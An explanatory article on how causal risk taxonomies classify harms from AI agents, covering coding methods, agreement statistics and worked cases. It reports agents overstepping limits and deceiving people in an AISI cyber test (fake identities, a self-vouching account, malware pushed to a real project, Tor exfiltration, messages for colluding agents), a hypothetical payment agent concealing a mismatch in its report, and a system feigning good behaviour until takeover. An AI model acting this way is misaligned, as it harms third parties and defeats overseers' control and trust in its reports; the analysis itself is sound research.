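# How risk taxonomies classify the causes of harm from AI agents

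## The three categories and what an AI agent does

A causal classification of AI risk sorts harms by how they come about, while other classifications sort them by what they damage, such as privacy, jobs or public safety. The usual criteria are whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after the system went into use. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. Its Causal Taxonomy, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives each risk one value each for Entity, Intent and Timing.

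An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and takes a series of actions toward it. All three questions are harder to answer for agents because a person supplies the goal but the agent picks the steps, often after reading text that strangers wrote. The older frameworks offer limited help because, as Slattery and colleagues observe, most of them focus on language models and contain little about agents.

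### What a causal classification is for

Knowing the cause of a harm helps people choose how to prevent it. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies causes on the grounds that people must understand how a system became dangerous to handle it properly. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by causal responsibility to find points of intervention. If a user sets out to do harm, the company behind the model can vet its users and block their requests. Vetting users achieves little when the problem lies in the model, and prevention then depends on training, oversight and limits on what the system can access.

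Applying the same few causal labels to every entry in a database also lets researchers count risks by category and see which ones earlier writers emphasized or overlooked. Slattery and colleagues found many more risks placed after deployment than before it, and they warn that this emphasis may hide threats that arise during development. These counts reflect how much attention a risk has received, since each entry is a risk that somebody described, and a risk described in many papers enters the database many times. The repository does not estimate how often the harms occur.

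Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use training requirements to address risks from human decisions and technical standards to address risks from the actions of AI systems. They also remind companies that many "AI risks" call for human intervention in design, development or governance. These two pieces of advice are in slight tension, because the label "AI" may lead a regulator to choose technical standards but doesn't specify which people should have to meet them.

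These uses require different things from a classification. A long list of everyone who could have stepped in is useful for prevention, but counting is much easier with one label per case. A regulator needs a party that can carry out the duty, which may not be the one that acted last before the harm.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The Causal Taxonomy is derived from a table by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which Slattery and colleagues cite in its 2016 version. The table uses two stages, before and after deployment, and four kinds of cause to classify how an AI system becomes hazardous. Three of the causes are outside the system: someone's deliberate act, a mistake, or the environment. The fourth, "independently", covers changes the system makes to itself. The examples below are shortened from Yampolskiy's.

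| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) Someone builds the software as a weapon, or an insider sabotages it | (b) A hacker reverses a sign in the system's objective, or someone orders it to do something illegal |
| By mistake | (c) Designers leave a bug or specify the wrong goal | (d) The system misinterprets a command, or a user issues a badly thought-out one |
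| Environment | (e) The AI arrives complete from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (f) A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | (g) A system improves itself and develops goals of its own | (h) A superhuman system behaves well for years while waiting to take over |

Pathways (b) and (d) already contain much of what matters for agents, though some of the taxonomy looks exotic now. Yampolskiy expected off-the-shelf AI with what he called a "just add goals" architecture, in which the buyer supplies the goal and the software does the rest. He thought such products would make it much easier to use a safe system for harmful purposes. He also considered deliberate malice the most serious cause, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault as well.

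He acknowledged that problems can enter at both stages, and that the line between the stages becomes "very blurry" for a system that keeps improving itself. Most of the problems he listed could have gone into several cells of his table, so he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur.

### From eight pathways to Entity, Intent and Timing

Slattery and colleagues started from this table because it was often cited by other researchers, simple, broad and adequately defined. They then tried it on samples from their database and changed it where the samples did not fit. They recorded those changes in Appendix A of an earlier version of the paper and in a supplementary note to the current one. The changes help explain what the finished categories can and cannot express.

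The team made the first change before coding began, splitting the pathways into separate variables for cause and intent because "on purpose" meant both that the cause lay outside the system and that somebody intended it. Cause could be internal, external, both or unclear. Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear. "On purpose" became external and intentional, "by mistake" became external and unintentional, and "independently" became internal and unintentional. The last translation is odd because pathway (h) includes a system that feigns good behavior until it can seize control, which is "unintentional" only if the intention in question is the designers'. Still, the separate variables let coders record a harm as both internal and intentional, a combination that none of the eight pathways translated into.

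Three of the authors then coded a set of risks but could not fix the scope of "Cause", since intent and timing seemed to be causes too. They had mostly been recording the main actor in each description, a human or the AI, so they replaced "Cause" with "Actor". They moved the value "environmental" from Intent to Actor because coders had used it only to mark that no actor was present. They also wanted to separate vague descriptions from descriptions of something that was neither human nor AI, such as the aliens discussed in one paper.

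After two authors completed a second round, the team cut every category to three values and dropped "Both". Most of the clearly described risks were attributed to either a human or an AI and fell either before or after deployment, so two main values and an "Other" seemed simpler than a longer list.

Four experts and prospective users reviewed the third version. One objected that "Actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, because people kill with guns but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "Entity" and rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found underspecified.

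The objection was fair, but the new word, "AI", avoids the problem without solving it. A program that only sorts photographs and an agent that can spend a company's money both count as "AI", and the scheme doesn't distinguish between them. The earlier change from "Cause" to "Actor" gave coders something they could find in a text, but it also left out causes that are not actors, such as a missing safeguard or a badly chosen permission.

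The current definitions run as follows, with the wording slightly condensed.

| Category | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action made by humans causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action made by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk arises from human-AI interaction and not from either alone, or the causing entity is ambiguous or unspecified |
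| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The description does not clearly specify the intentionality |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment of the AI |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment of the AI model |
| | Other | The risk spans both phases, or the description gives no clear time |

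Each of the three categories has three values, which makes 27 possible combinations, and every risk receives exactly one combination. Intent depends on whether the outcome was expected in the pursuit of "a goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean the point at which end users, not just developers, are using the product.

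The definition of "Other" has also broadened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "Other" under Entity as some other reason or an ambiguous one. The 2026 paper adds human-AI interaction to that definition and expands "Other" under Timing to include risks that span both phases. This brings back the "Both" category from the early drafts, but combines it with "unspecified" under one label. An entry marked "Other" under Entity might therefore mean that a person and a machine produced the harm together, or only that the source was vague, and these are very different findings for harms from agents. The paper acknowledges that many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI systems, and that choosing between the two simplifies them.

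### A case that fits

The categories work well on the kind of case their designers mostly dealt with. Suppose a man uses a video generator to imitate a company's finance director and sends the clip to an employee, who transfers money to him. Entity is Human, since he decided to commit the fraud and the generator only produced the footage he asked for. Intent is Intentional, because the deception was the outcome he expected. Timing is Post-deployment, because the generator was already a public product. In Yampolskiy's table, the case belongs to pathway (b), where Slattery and colleagues also place a person who generates fake news for political gain.

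Other schemes classify the fraudster the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of general-purpose AI, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary by an association of security professionals, places fraud with fabricated video under malicious use. Grey and Segerie use almost the same division: misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals other than the ones people intended) and systemic risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent. It adds mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks, where no single agent is at fault.

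All of these separate a person who means harm from a system that goes wrong, roughly as Entity and Intent do, and add a place for harms with no single culprit. None of them uses Timing as a main division. They also allow more overlap. Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not a categorization, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's control. They would treat that as both misuse and misalignment and apply the remedies for each. The Causal Taxonomy allows only one value, which would presumably be Other for a case like this.

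*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) adapts MIT's categories for India and splits Timing into development, deployment and usage. It attributes the making of deepfakes (fabricated videos) to the end user and treats it as intentional, but locates the root cause in the design of the system, which lacked safeguards strong enough to refuse. As a rule of thumb, it counts a harm as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Both attributions can be true of the fake video, since the man chose to commit fraud and the company that built the generator could have made the fraud harder. A single value under Entity can record only the man's choice.

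### How an agent works

Unlike the video generator, an agent takes actions between the request and the result. Inside Privacy's legal commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. A tool here is any software the agent can operate, such as a browser, a mailbox, a payment service or a command line.

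The core of a typical agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around the model performs actions the model cannot perform by itself, such as opening a mailbox or moving money. The two work in a loop. The program first gives the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a plan, or at least a first step, along with a tool call, which is a short formatted request that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step based on all the text so far. The loop continues until the model produces a final message instead of another tool call, or until the program or a person stops it.

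Usually no one, including the person who sets the goal, sees an agent's steps in advance, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The German research center DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report Published* concludes that humans therefore have less control over what agents do, which makes unreliable behavior a more serious problem.

Four kinds of party can affect such a run. The developer trains the model. The operator sets up and runs the agent, and chooses its tools and permissions. The user gives it the task. An outsider is anyone else whose text or software reaches the agent during the run. One party may fill several roles; the company behind a public chatbot is often both developer and operator.

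In a hypothetical example, a wholesale firm has an accounts agent that can read the firm's invoice mailbox, look up suppliers in its register and make payments. An AI company developed the model. The firm's IT department is the operator, and it lets the agent make payments under £5,000 without anyone's approval. The user is a clerk in the accounts office. The outsiders are the suppliers and anyone else who can email the mailbox. On Friday the clerk tells the agent to clear this week's unpaid invoices. This is a delegated goal, because she specifies the outcome and leaves the agent to decide how to achieve it.

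1. The model drafts a plan: find the invoices, check each supplier, pay.
2. It calls the mailbox tool to search for invoices that arrived since Monday. The program returns the text of six emails.
3. It looks up the six suppliers in the register. Five match. The sixth invoice, for £3,200, gives a bank account that differs from the one on file.
4. Neither the clerk's instruction nor the operator's covers this. The model could produce a payment to the account on file, a payment to the account on the invoice, or a question to the clerk. It could also leave the invoice unpaid.
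5. It calls the payment service six times, using the account on the invoice for the sixth supplier, and then reports to the clerk that the week's invoices are clear.

The firm has lost £3,200 if the account belongs to someone else, but nothing if the supplier really has changed banks. The clerk asked for the invoice to be paid and never saw the account number. The number came from an email written outside the firm, and the model's output used it instead of the one in the register. The payment went through unchecked because of a limit the IT department had set before the invoice arrived.

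## How the categories are applied and how often coders agree

A coder entering the wholesale firm's £3,200 payment in a database would have to choose one value each for Entity, Intent and Timing. The rules for choosing come from the AI Risk Repository, where coders work from other researchers' descriptions of risks. Projects that record real incidents have since adopted the same categories and use a language model to label the incidents.

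### One coder and one value

Slattery and colleagues divided the coding among three authors. Each risk had one coder, who read it, chose its values and took doubtful cases to the team. The coders followed the wording of the source and did not infer intentions that were not stated there. If a description covered two values of a category, such as harm both before and after deployment, they chose Other, which left both values out of the record. In the Domain Taxonomy, the repository's companion scheme for types of harm, they instead put a risk that fitted two domains into the more relevant one.

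The 2025 version of the paper gives examples of risks coded as Other. One source describes possible threats from the complex toolchain behind language models. Entity is coded as Other because either people or AI might exploit the toolchain. A second source describes privacy problems that external tools, such as web services, create for applications built on language models. Intent is coded as Other because the source doesn't indicate whether anyone would cause those problems on purpose.

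Coders follow the source's wording, which keeps their own theories out of the database but makes the results depend on how each source phrases a risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions of bias ultimately concerned human developers and designers, but used phrases such as "the model generates…", which implicate the AI system. The coders recorded 70% of the risks under unfair discrimination as caused by AI and 15% as caused by humans, and some of that gap may be due to the sources' phrasing.

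Only one person coded each risk, so agreement between coders on the labels can't be measured. The team did measure agreement at an earlier step, when two authors screened the same 23 articles for inclusion and agreed on 21. The team has not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably, and recommends a study with outside coders.

### What the labels add up to

The 2025 version covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The team coded 1,390 of these risks (86%), set aside 135 that gave too little information and discarded 87 that did not meet its definition of risk. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* announced a newer release, Version 4, which added nine frameworks. The paper published in March 2026 reports 1,480 coded risks out of 1,725, again 86%.

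| Category | Value | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 39% | 38% |
| | AI | 41% | 42% |
| | Other | 20% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | 34% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Other | 31% | 30% (remainder) |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 62% |
| | Other | 25% | 25% |

The shares barely moved, as one would expect when an update adds only 90 coded risks to 1,390.

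In the 2025 data, two of the 27 possible combinations make up a third of the database. Intentional human acts after deployment account for 18%, and unintended AI behavior after deployment accounts for 15%. These roughly match the categories that other schemes call misuse and malfunction. Carelessly giving an agent too much access would fall under Human, Unintentional and Post-deployment, which accounts for 5%.

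The subdomain "loss of human agency and autonomy" includes the delegation of key decisions to AI systems, so it most closely matches what people do when they give an agent a goal. It also has the largest share of Other under Entity of all 24 subdomains, at 45%, with 29% Human and 26% AI. Slattery and colleagues suggest that where a subdomain's labels are this mixed, the literature is less coherent or the risk is more complex. The coding rule could also explain the large share of Other, because coders must choose Other when they find both a person and a machine in a sentence, and a sentence about people handing decisions to machines has both.

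The coding of multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, looks much more settled, with 70% labelled AI, 7% Human and 24% Other. Yet people decide which agents to connect and what each may do. Descriptions of these risks tend to make the agents the subject, as in "agents collude", and that may be enough to produce the AI label. The 70% also reflects how a handful of authors chose to write, since each of the two subdomains holds only around 40 entries and about 5% of the documents mention multi-agent risks.

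### From described risks to reported incidents

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the MIT scheme perhaps the most prominent causal taxonomy, and notes that its designers created it for risks, although others now use it for incidents. Coding an incident is different from coding a risk, because a risk entry describes a type of event in a sentence or two, while an incident is a single event, often with several news reports that emphasize different people.

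The AI Incident Database collects incident reports from the public and from experts. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the tool he built to label them. It sends the reports on each incident to a language model, which summarizes them, identifies the harms and assigns the domain and causal values. In a second request, the model rates how severe the harms were. The tool stores a short justification for every label so that people can trace mistakes. Spot-checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius gives no such estimate for the causal labels.

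The database displays causal labels for 988 incidents. The last column below, calculated from those counts, shows how often two coders would agree if they ignored the reports and assigned values at random in the same proportions.

| Category | Incidents | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, Human 281, Other 8 | 58% |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, Intentional 416, Other 12 | 50% |
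| Timing | Post-deployment 958, Pre-deployment 22, Other 8 | 94% |

Other accounts for a fifth of the risks under Entity but less than 1% of the incidents. News reports may be more specific about who did what, or a language model given three options may tend to choose human or AI. The counts cannot separate these explanations. The database still uses the older definition of Other, which doesn't include human-AI interaction, so the model had less reason to choose it when a person and an AI both contributed. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, drops Other entirely. Each incident receives one of eight combinations, and a coder has to choose between human and AI even if the harm needed both.

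The timing category barely distinguishes incidents from one another. People usually report an incident after it harms someone, which usually happens while a product is in use, so a flaw from training that hurts people a year later can easily be coded as Post-deployment.

These 988 incidents are only part of the collection. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives 1618 as the newest incident number at the end of July 2026. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which grew out of Mylius's tool, now covers 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* classifies 51% of incidents as intentional and 2% as pre-deployment.

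According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the shares of incidents labeled Intentional and Human both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share labeled Pre-deployment never exceeded a few percent. Fraud and scams grew as a share of reports over the same years, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The rise in the Intentional and Human labels is therefore probably due in large part to more reports of fabricated media. Reporting is voluntary, so a change in what people choose to report would look the same as a change in what happens. Either way, the figures don't show that harms from agents are becoming more intentional.

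### The June 2026 pilot

The tracker's language model needs to label incidents about as consistently as experts do. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first test. The team picked ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains of harm and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately. They had the same instructions as the models and were told not to use outside knowledge.

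Each reviewer classified the incidents under five schemes: the Causal Taxonomy, the seven domains, the 24 subdomains, a scale of harm severity and the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. Eight models did the same classification task. Four were Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which the tracker already used. The others were Kimi K2.5, GPT 5.2 and two models from Google, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

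For schemes with ordered levels, the team used a weighted kappa, a score that gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the AI Act levels. For the Causal Taxonomy, the team counted exact matches across 30 ratings, three for each incident. In the written discussion of that result, the team gave no percentage for the reviewers but wrote that every model "cleared the Causal baseline comfortably", which made the taxonomy the easiest of the five schemes for the models. The reviewers must have disagreed on at least a few of the 30 ratings, because no model could have beaten perfect agreement.

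The models did worst on the AI Act levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. The team then added clarifications to the instructions, after which Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. The team developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. They plan to hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check this.

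A model can beat the human baseline without being more accurate than the reviewers, because the two scores measure different things. The baseline compares the two reviewers' labels with each other, while a model's score compares its labels with the ones the reviewers settled on together. Suppose a category has two values, and two reviewers and a model each choose correctly 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. The reviewers will agree with each other about 75% of the time. If their discussions always end at the right answer, the model will match the consensus 85% of the time and so beat the baseline.

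*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern without using a consensus label. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, kappa averaged 0.69 between the model and individual humans and 0.56 between pairs of humans. With so few pairs of raters, the comparison has negligible statistical power, according to the paper.

The MIT pilot has the same weakness. If the reviewers had matched on 24 of the 30 causal ratings, their agreement would be 80%, but the usual 95% interval would run from about 63% to 90%. That interval is too narrow, because the three ratings of each incident are not independent. The agreement figure also pools three categories that differ greatly in difficulty. If coders assigned values at random, in the proportions found in the AI Incident Database, they would agree on about two-thirds of the pooled ratings, largely because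 of Timing. The pilot chose its incidents by domain, so its mix may differ.

A sample of ten can expose a gross failure, as it did with the AI Act levels, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. The pooled figure also doesn't show whether Entity or Intent caused the disagreements. The team didn't select incidents by whether an agent was involved, so the pilot offers little guidance on agents in particular. The MIT AI Risk Initiative presents the pilot as groundwork for a larger validation study and, on its tracker page, *How is AI harming us?*, advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

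### Why coders can agree and still miss a cause

Even in a larger study, coders could agree closely on incidents that fit more than one class. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes. Its author and an engineer at Meta labeled 20 incidents separately and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1.00, but the engineer identified four as structurally ambiguous. In two of these, a model invented legal advice or citations, so the mechanism belonged to one class and the resulting legal liability to another. An error by a Waymo self-driving car also fell between two classes, and both coders chose the one that matched the named cause.

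*Evaluation Blindness* treats its two coders' perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) as strong evidence that its classes are unambiguous enough for experts to apply consistently. The score is at least as good evidence that the coders made the same choice when a case fit more than one class. Each such choice left the other fitting classes out of the record, and kappa does not measure that loss.

The accounts agent shows how this could happen with Entity and Intent. Suppose the account on the sixth invoice belonged to a fraudster. One newspaper reports that an AI agent paid £3,200 to the wrong account, and coders who follow its wording choose AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment. Another reports that a fraudster tricked a wholesale firm, and coders who read that article choose Human, Intentional and Post-deployment. The coders might agree perfectly on each article, but the two records of the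 same payment would match only on Timing. Neither record would include the IT department's £5,000 limit, which is the easiest factor to change.

A clear coding rule can have the same effect. Aggarwal and colleagues name the AI system as the responsible entity when a failure is intrinsic to its design, such as a service that malfunctions because of poor localization. Coders could apply that rule very consistently, but each time they would leave the people who made the design decision out of the record.

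The AI Incident Tracker (2025) preserves some of this detail outside the labels. Its June 2025 update added a fishbone diagram, which groups possible causes into branches, for each incident. It also began to list ambiguities and alternative interpretations. Readers can see these when they open an incident, but the published shares and trends come from the labels alone, so a regulator who relies on them would miss the other causes.

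### The authors' defense and four tests

Slattery and colleagues write in the 2025 version that their taxonomies may trade accuracy for "clarity, simplicity, and exhaustiveness", and that particular uses, such as technical risk evaluation, will require adaptation. They offer the repository as a common starting point and do not expect it to settle finer disagreements about how to classify risks. This tradeoff is reasonable for a catalog, since a more exact scheme might have been too slow to apply to so many frameworks.

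They also note that the repository does not record how severe a risk is or how risks affect one another, and they suggest that Timing might need more than two stages. The repository also does not separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained model, from the harms those risks lead to. This last omission matters a great deal for agents, because a single event can include both a condition, such as a generous spending limit, and its result, such as a loss of £3,200.

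The defense is weaker for incidents, because a simple label may remove the detail people need to prevent the next one. A causal category can be inadequate for prevention in several ways, which suggests four tests.

1. Does the category give one answer? A coder who knows all the facts should be able to choose a single value and defend it. Other passes only if it has one meaning.
2. Do coders agree on it? People working separately should choose the same value clearly more often than chance would produce. This has to hold for each category by itself, and for cases that involve agents.
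3. Does it keep the facts needed for prevention? Someone who reads only the record should be able to work out what could have stopped the harm. For the payment, that includes the spending limit and the account number that did not match the register.
4. Does it point to someone able to act? The record should lead to a person or organization that could make one of those changes. "AI" does not do this, because it fits both a fault in the developer's training and a permission the operator chose.

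A scheme can improve on one test at the expense of another. *RiskNet* removes the category Other, so coders must always give a definite answer. This may well raise agreement, but it forces them to discard a cause whenever a person and a machine both contributed. Coding every contribution would preserve those causes and the people behind them, but it would also give coders many more chances to disagree.

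## Human or AI cause when agents pursue delegated goals through tools and other agents

Suppose nobody tried to defraud the wholesale firm. Instead, the supplier's bookkeeper mistyped the account number on the sixth invoice, the agent paid £3,200 into a stranger's account, and the bank couldn't get the money back. The firm still owes the supplier. A coder filling in Entity still has to choose between the people who arranged for the payment and the agent that chose where to send it.

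### Who decided what

The clerk's instruction specified an outcome and little else. She didn't say which invoices counted as this week's, or which account to use if an invoice didn't match the register. People leave out such details because a colleague would know them or ask. An agent has to fill them in too. Saying that the agent "decided" something means only that several next steps were possible and the model's output determined which one it took.

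| Stage | Decided by a person | Decided by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The clerk wants this week's unpaid invoices cleared | Nothing yet |
| Filling in the gaps | The clerk leaves the details open | "This week's" means received since Monday, and "clear" means pay in full |
| Choosing intermediate goals | The IT department supplies the tools but no order of work | Find the invoices, check each supplier, pay |
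| Handling the mismatch | Nobody has made a rule for it | Use the account on the invoice and don't ask |
| Calling the payment service | The IT department allows payments under £5,000 without approval | The amount, the account and the moment of payment |
| Reporting back | The clerk accepts the report | Leave the mismatch out |

The agent decided alone only when it handled the mismatch, and it did so because no person had thought of that case in advance.

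*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how an agent interpreted it. In one example, a contractor tells an office chatbot about a trip to Sydney for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes this on in a plain sentence to a booking agent. The sentence is accurate but gives no departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

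Reid and colleagues propose a form with a field for each detail, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. The contractor could also have named the airport, and the booking agent could have asked without a form. But only the people who designed the handoff could have prevented the same mistake for every later traveler, and they do not appear in the exchange.

The wholesale firm would face the same problem if its accounts agent handed payments to a second agent. The accounts agent would send a name, an amount and an account number. It had noticed that the number didn't match the register, but the second agent wouldn't know this unless the handoff included a field for reporting it.

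### Two true answers

Human and AI are both correct under Entity, because people's decisions and the agent's each helped cause the loss. The loss had at least three but-for causes, meaning factors without which it would not have happened: the clerk's request, the bookkeeper's slip and the model's choice of account. The £5,000 limit is a fourth if a person approving the payment would have noticed the mismatch.

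The clerk's request explains why the firm paid anything on Friday, and the model's output explains why the money went to the wrong account even though the register held the right one. Two coders could agree on all of these facts and still choose different values because one was explaining the payment and the other was explaining the wrong account.

A rule for picking one cause would settle the code, but different rules give different codes. If the last actor counts, the code is AI, because the agent called the payment service. A rule that counts the first actor gives Human for every delegated goal, because some person always acts before the agent. It is still hard to say which person, since the clerk acted before the agent, the IT department before the clerk, and the developer before all of them.

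Choosing the party with the most control doesn't determine the category either. The agent had the most options at the moment of payment, which suggests AI. But the IT department could have required approval for any account not in the register, so it had the most control over whether such a payment was possible at all, which suggests Human.

The value Other fits this case better, since it now covers human-AI interaction. But the same reasoning applies to nearly every harm from a delegated goal, because a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. If they applied the definition consistently, coders would classify most incidents with agents as Other, and Entity would no longer distinguish between them.

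Some evidence suggests that these mixed cases are common. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for agents in 2,078 job tasks. Erroneous actions by agents made up the largest share, at 30.6%, and many of these risks arose at the boundary between people and agents. Workers who rated a sample from their own jobs found the scenarios plausible, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5. However, the prompt told the model to consider human interaction as one source of risk, which partly accounts for the risks found at that boundary. The shares also describe imagined cases, so they can't show how often such harms occur.

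### A security test that reached real people

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to explain a much more serious case. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Staff ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. Each agent worked unsupervised over many steps to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

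In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that were outside the task, some of them aimed at real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for keywords related to the challenge, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent found a public software project, apparently mistook it for part of the task, and proposed a code change containing malware. To get the change accepted, it emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. It also opened a second GitHub account, posed as another programmer and vouched for its own code.

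Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the pursuit of the task. The security writer Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The term fits delegated goals because a genie grants a wish by means the wisher did not choose.

People outside AISI stopped the attack on the project. A member of the public suspected the code, ran it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this, then swapped in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. A maintainer refused to approve the change.

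Separately, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but concluded that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

AISI, which was both operator and user, lists its own contributions. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In a number of runs, it had also misconfigured the task prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs they went out of bounds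 even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Observers disagree about how much these decisions explain. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets, while AISI did not anticipate behavior of this extent and severity. Willison's view supports classifying the cause as Human and AISI's supports AI, though they agree on what happened. A coder who followed the wording of the sources would probably choose AI, since AISI's title refers to "unsanctioned agent behaviour" and Out-Law's headline, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, names the agents as the attackers.

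Under the rule that the last actor counts, the cause is also coded as AI, but only because the attack failed. If a maintainer had believed the fake reviewer and approved the code, a human would have made the last decision before the harm. The cause would then have been coded as Human, even though the agent's actions were the same.

These runs are a rare case in which the people and the general setup stayed much the same while the model varied. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an out-of-scope action, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 across the other five models. AISI's decisions made the behavior possible but did not determine which runs included it. The percentages are rough because the misconfigured prompts affected only some runs and some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

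The case could also be a product of its setting, since AISI had asked for hacking. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* suggests that the setting doesn't fully explain it, because agents with routine office tasks such as document research sometimes took offensive actions too in a simulated company network. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

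### Harm across several agents

The agents at AISI also affected one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. AISI's staff had not connected the agents in their test, so a record of the staff's decisions would not include the link between them. METR (2026) describes agents that came across an unsanctioned message board and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

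Harm can also occur when every agent in a chain correctly follows a reasonable rule. Suppose the wholesale firm uses three agents. The first copies the details of each invoice into a shared file. The second updates the supplier register from that file, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The third pays an invoice only if its account number matches the register. The bookkeeper's mistyped number goes into the file and then into the register, so the third agent finds a match because it is comparing the wrong number with a copy of the same number.

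Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behavior emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts alone. They note that the whole can produce a bad result even when each part behaves well. The firm's loss is a mild case because, although testing each agent separately would have revealed nothing wrong, an engineer who looked at all three rules together could have predicted it.

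Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may fail to attribute an outcome to one agent. The log may be incomplete, or it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that investigators can name only the group of participating agents as the cause. For the firm, that would be accurate but not very useful. The firm needs to change the connection that someone in the IT department allowed, which lets the register take its account numbers from the invoices it is supposed to check.

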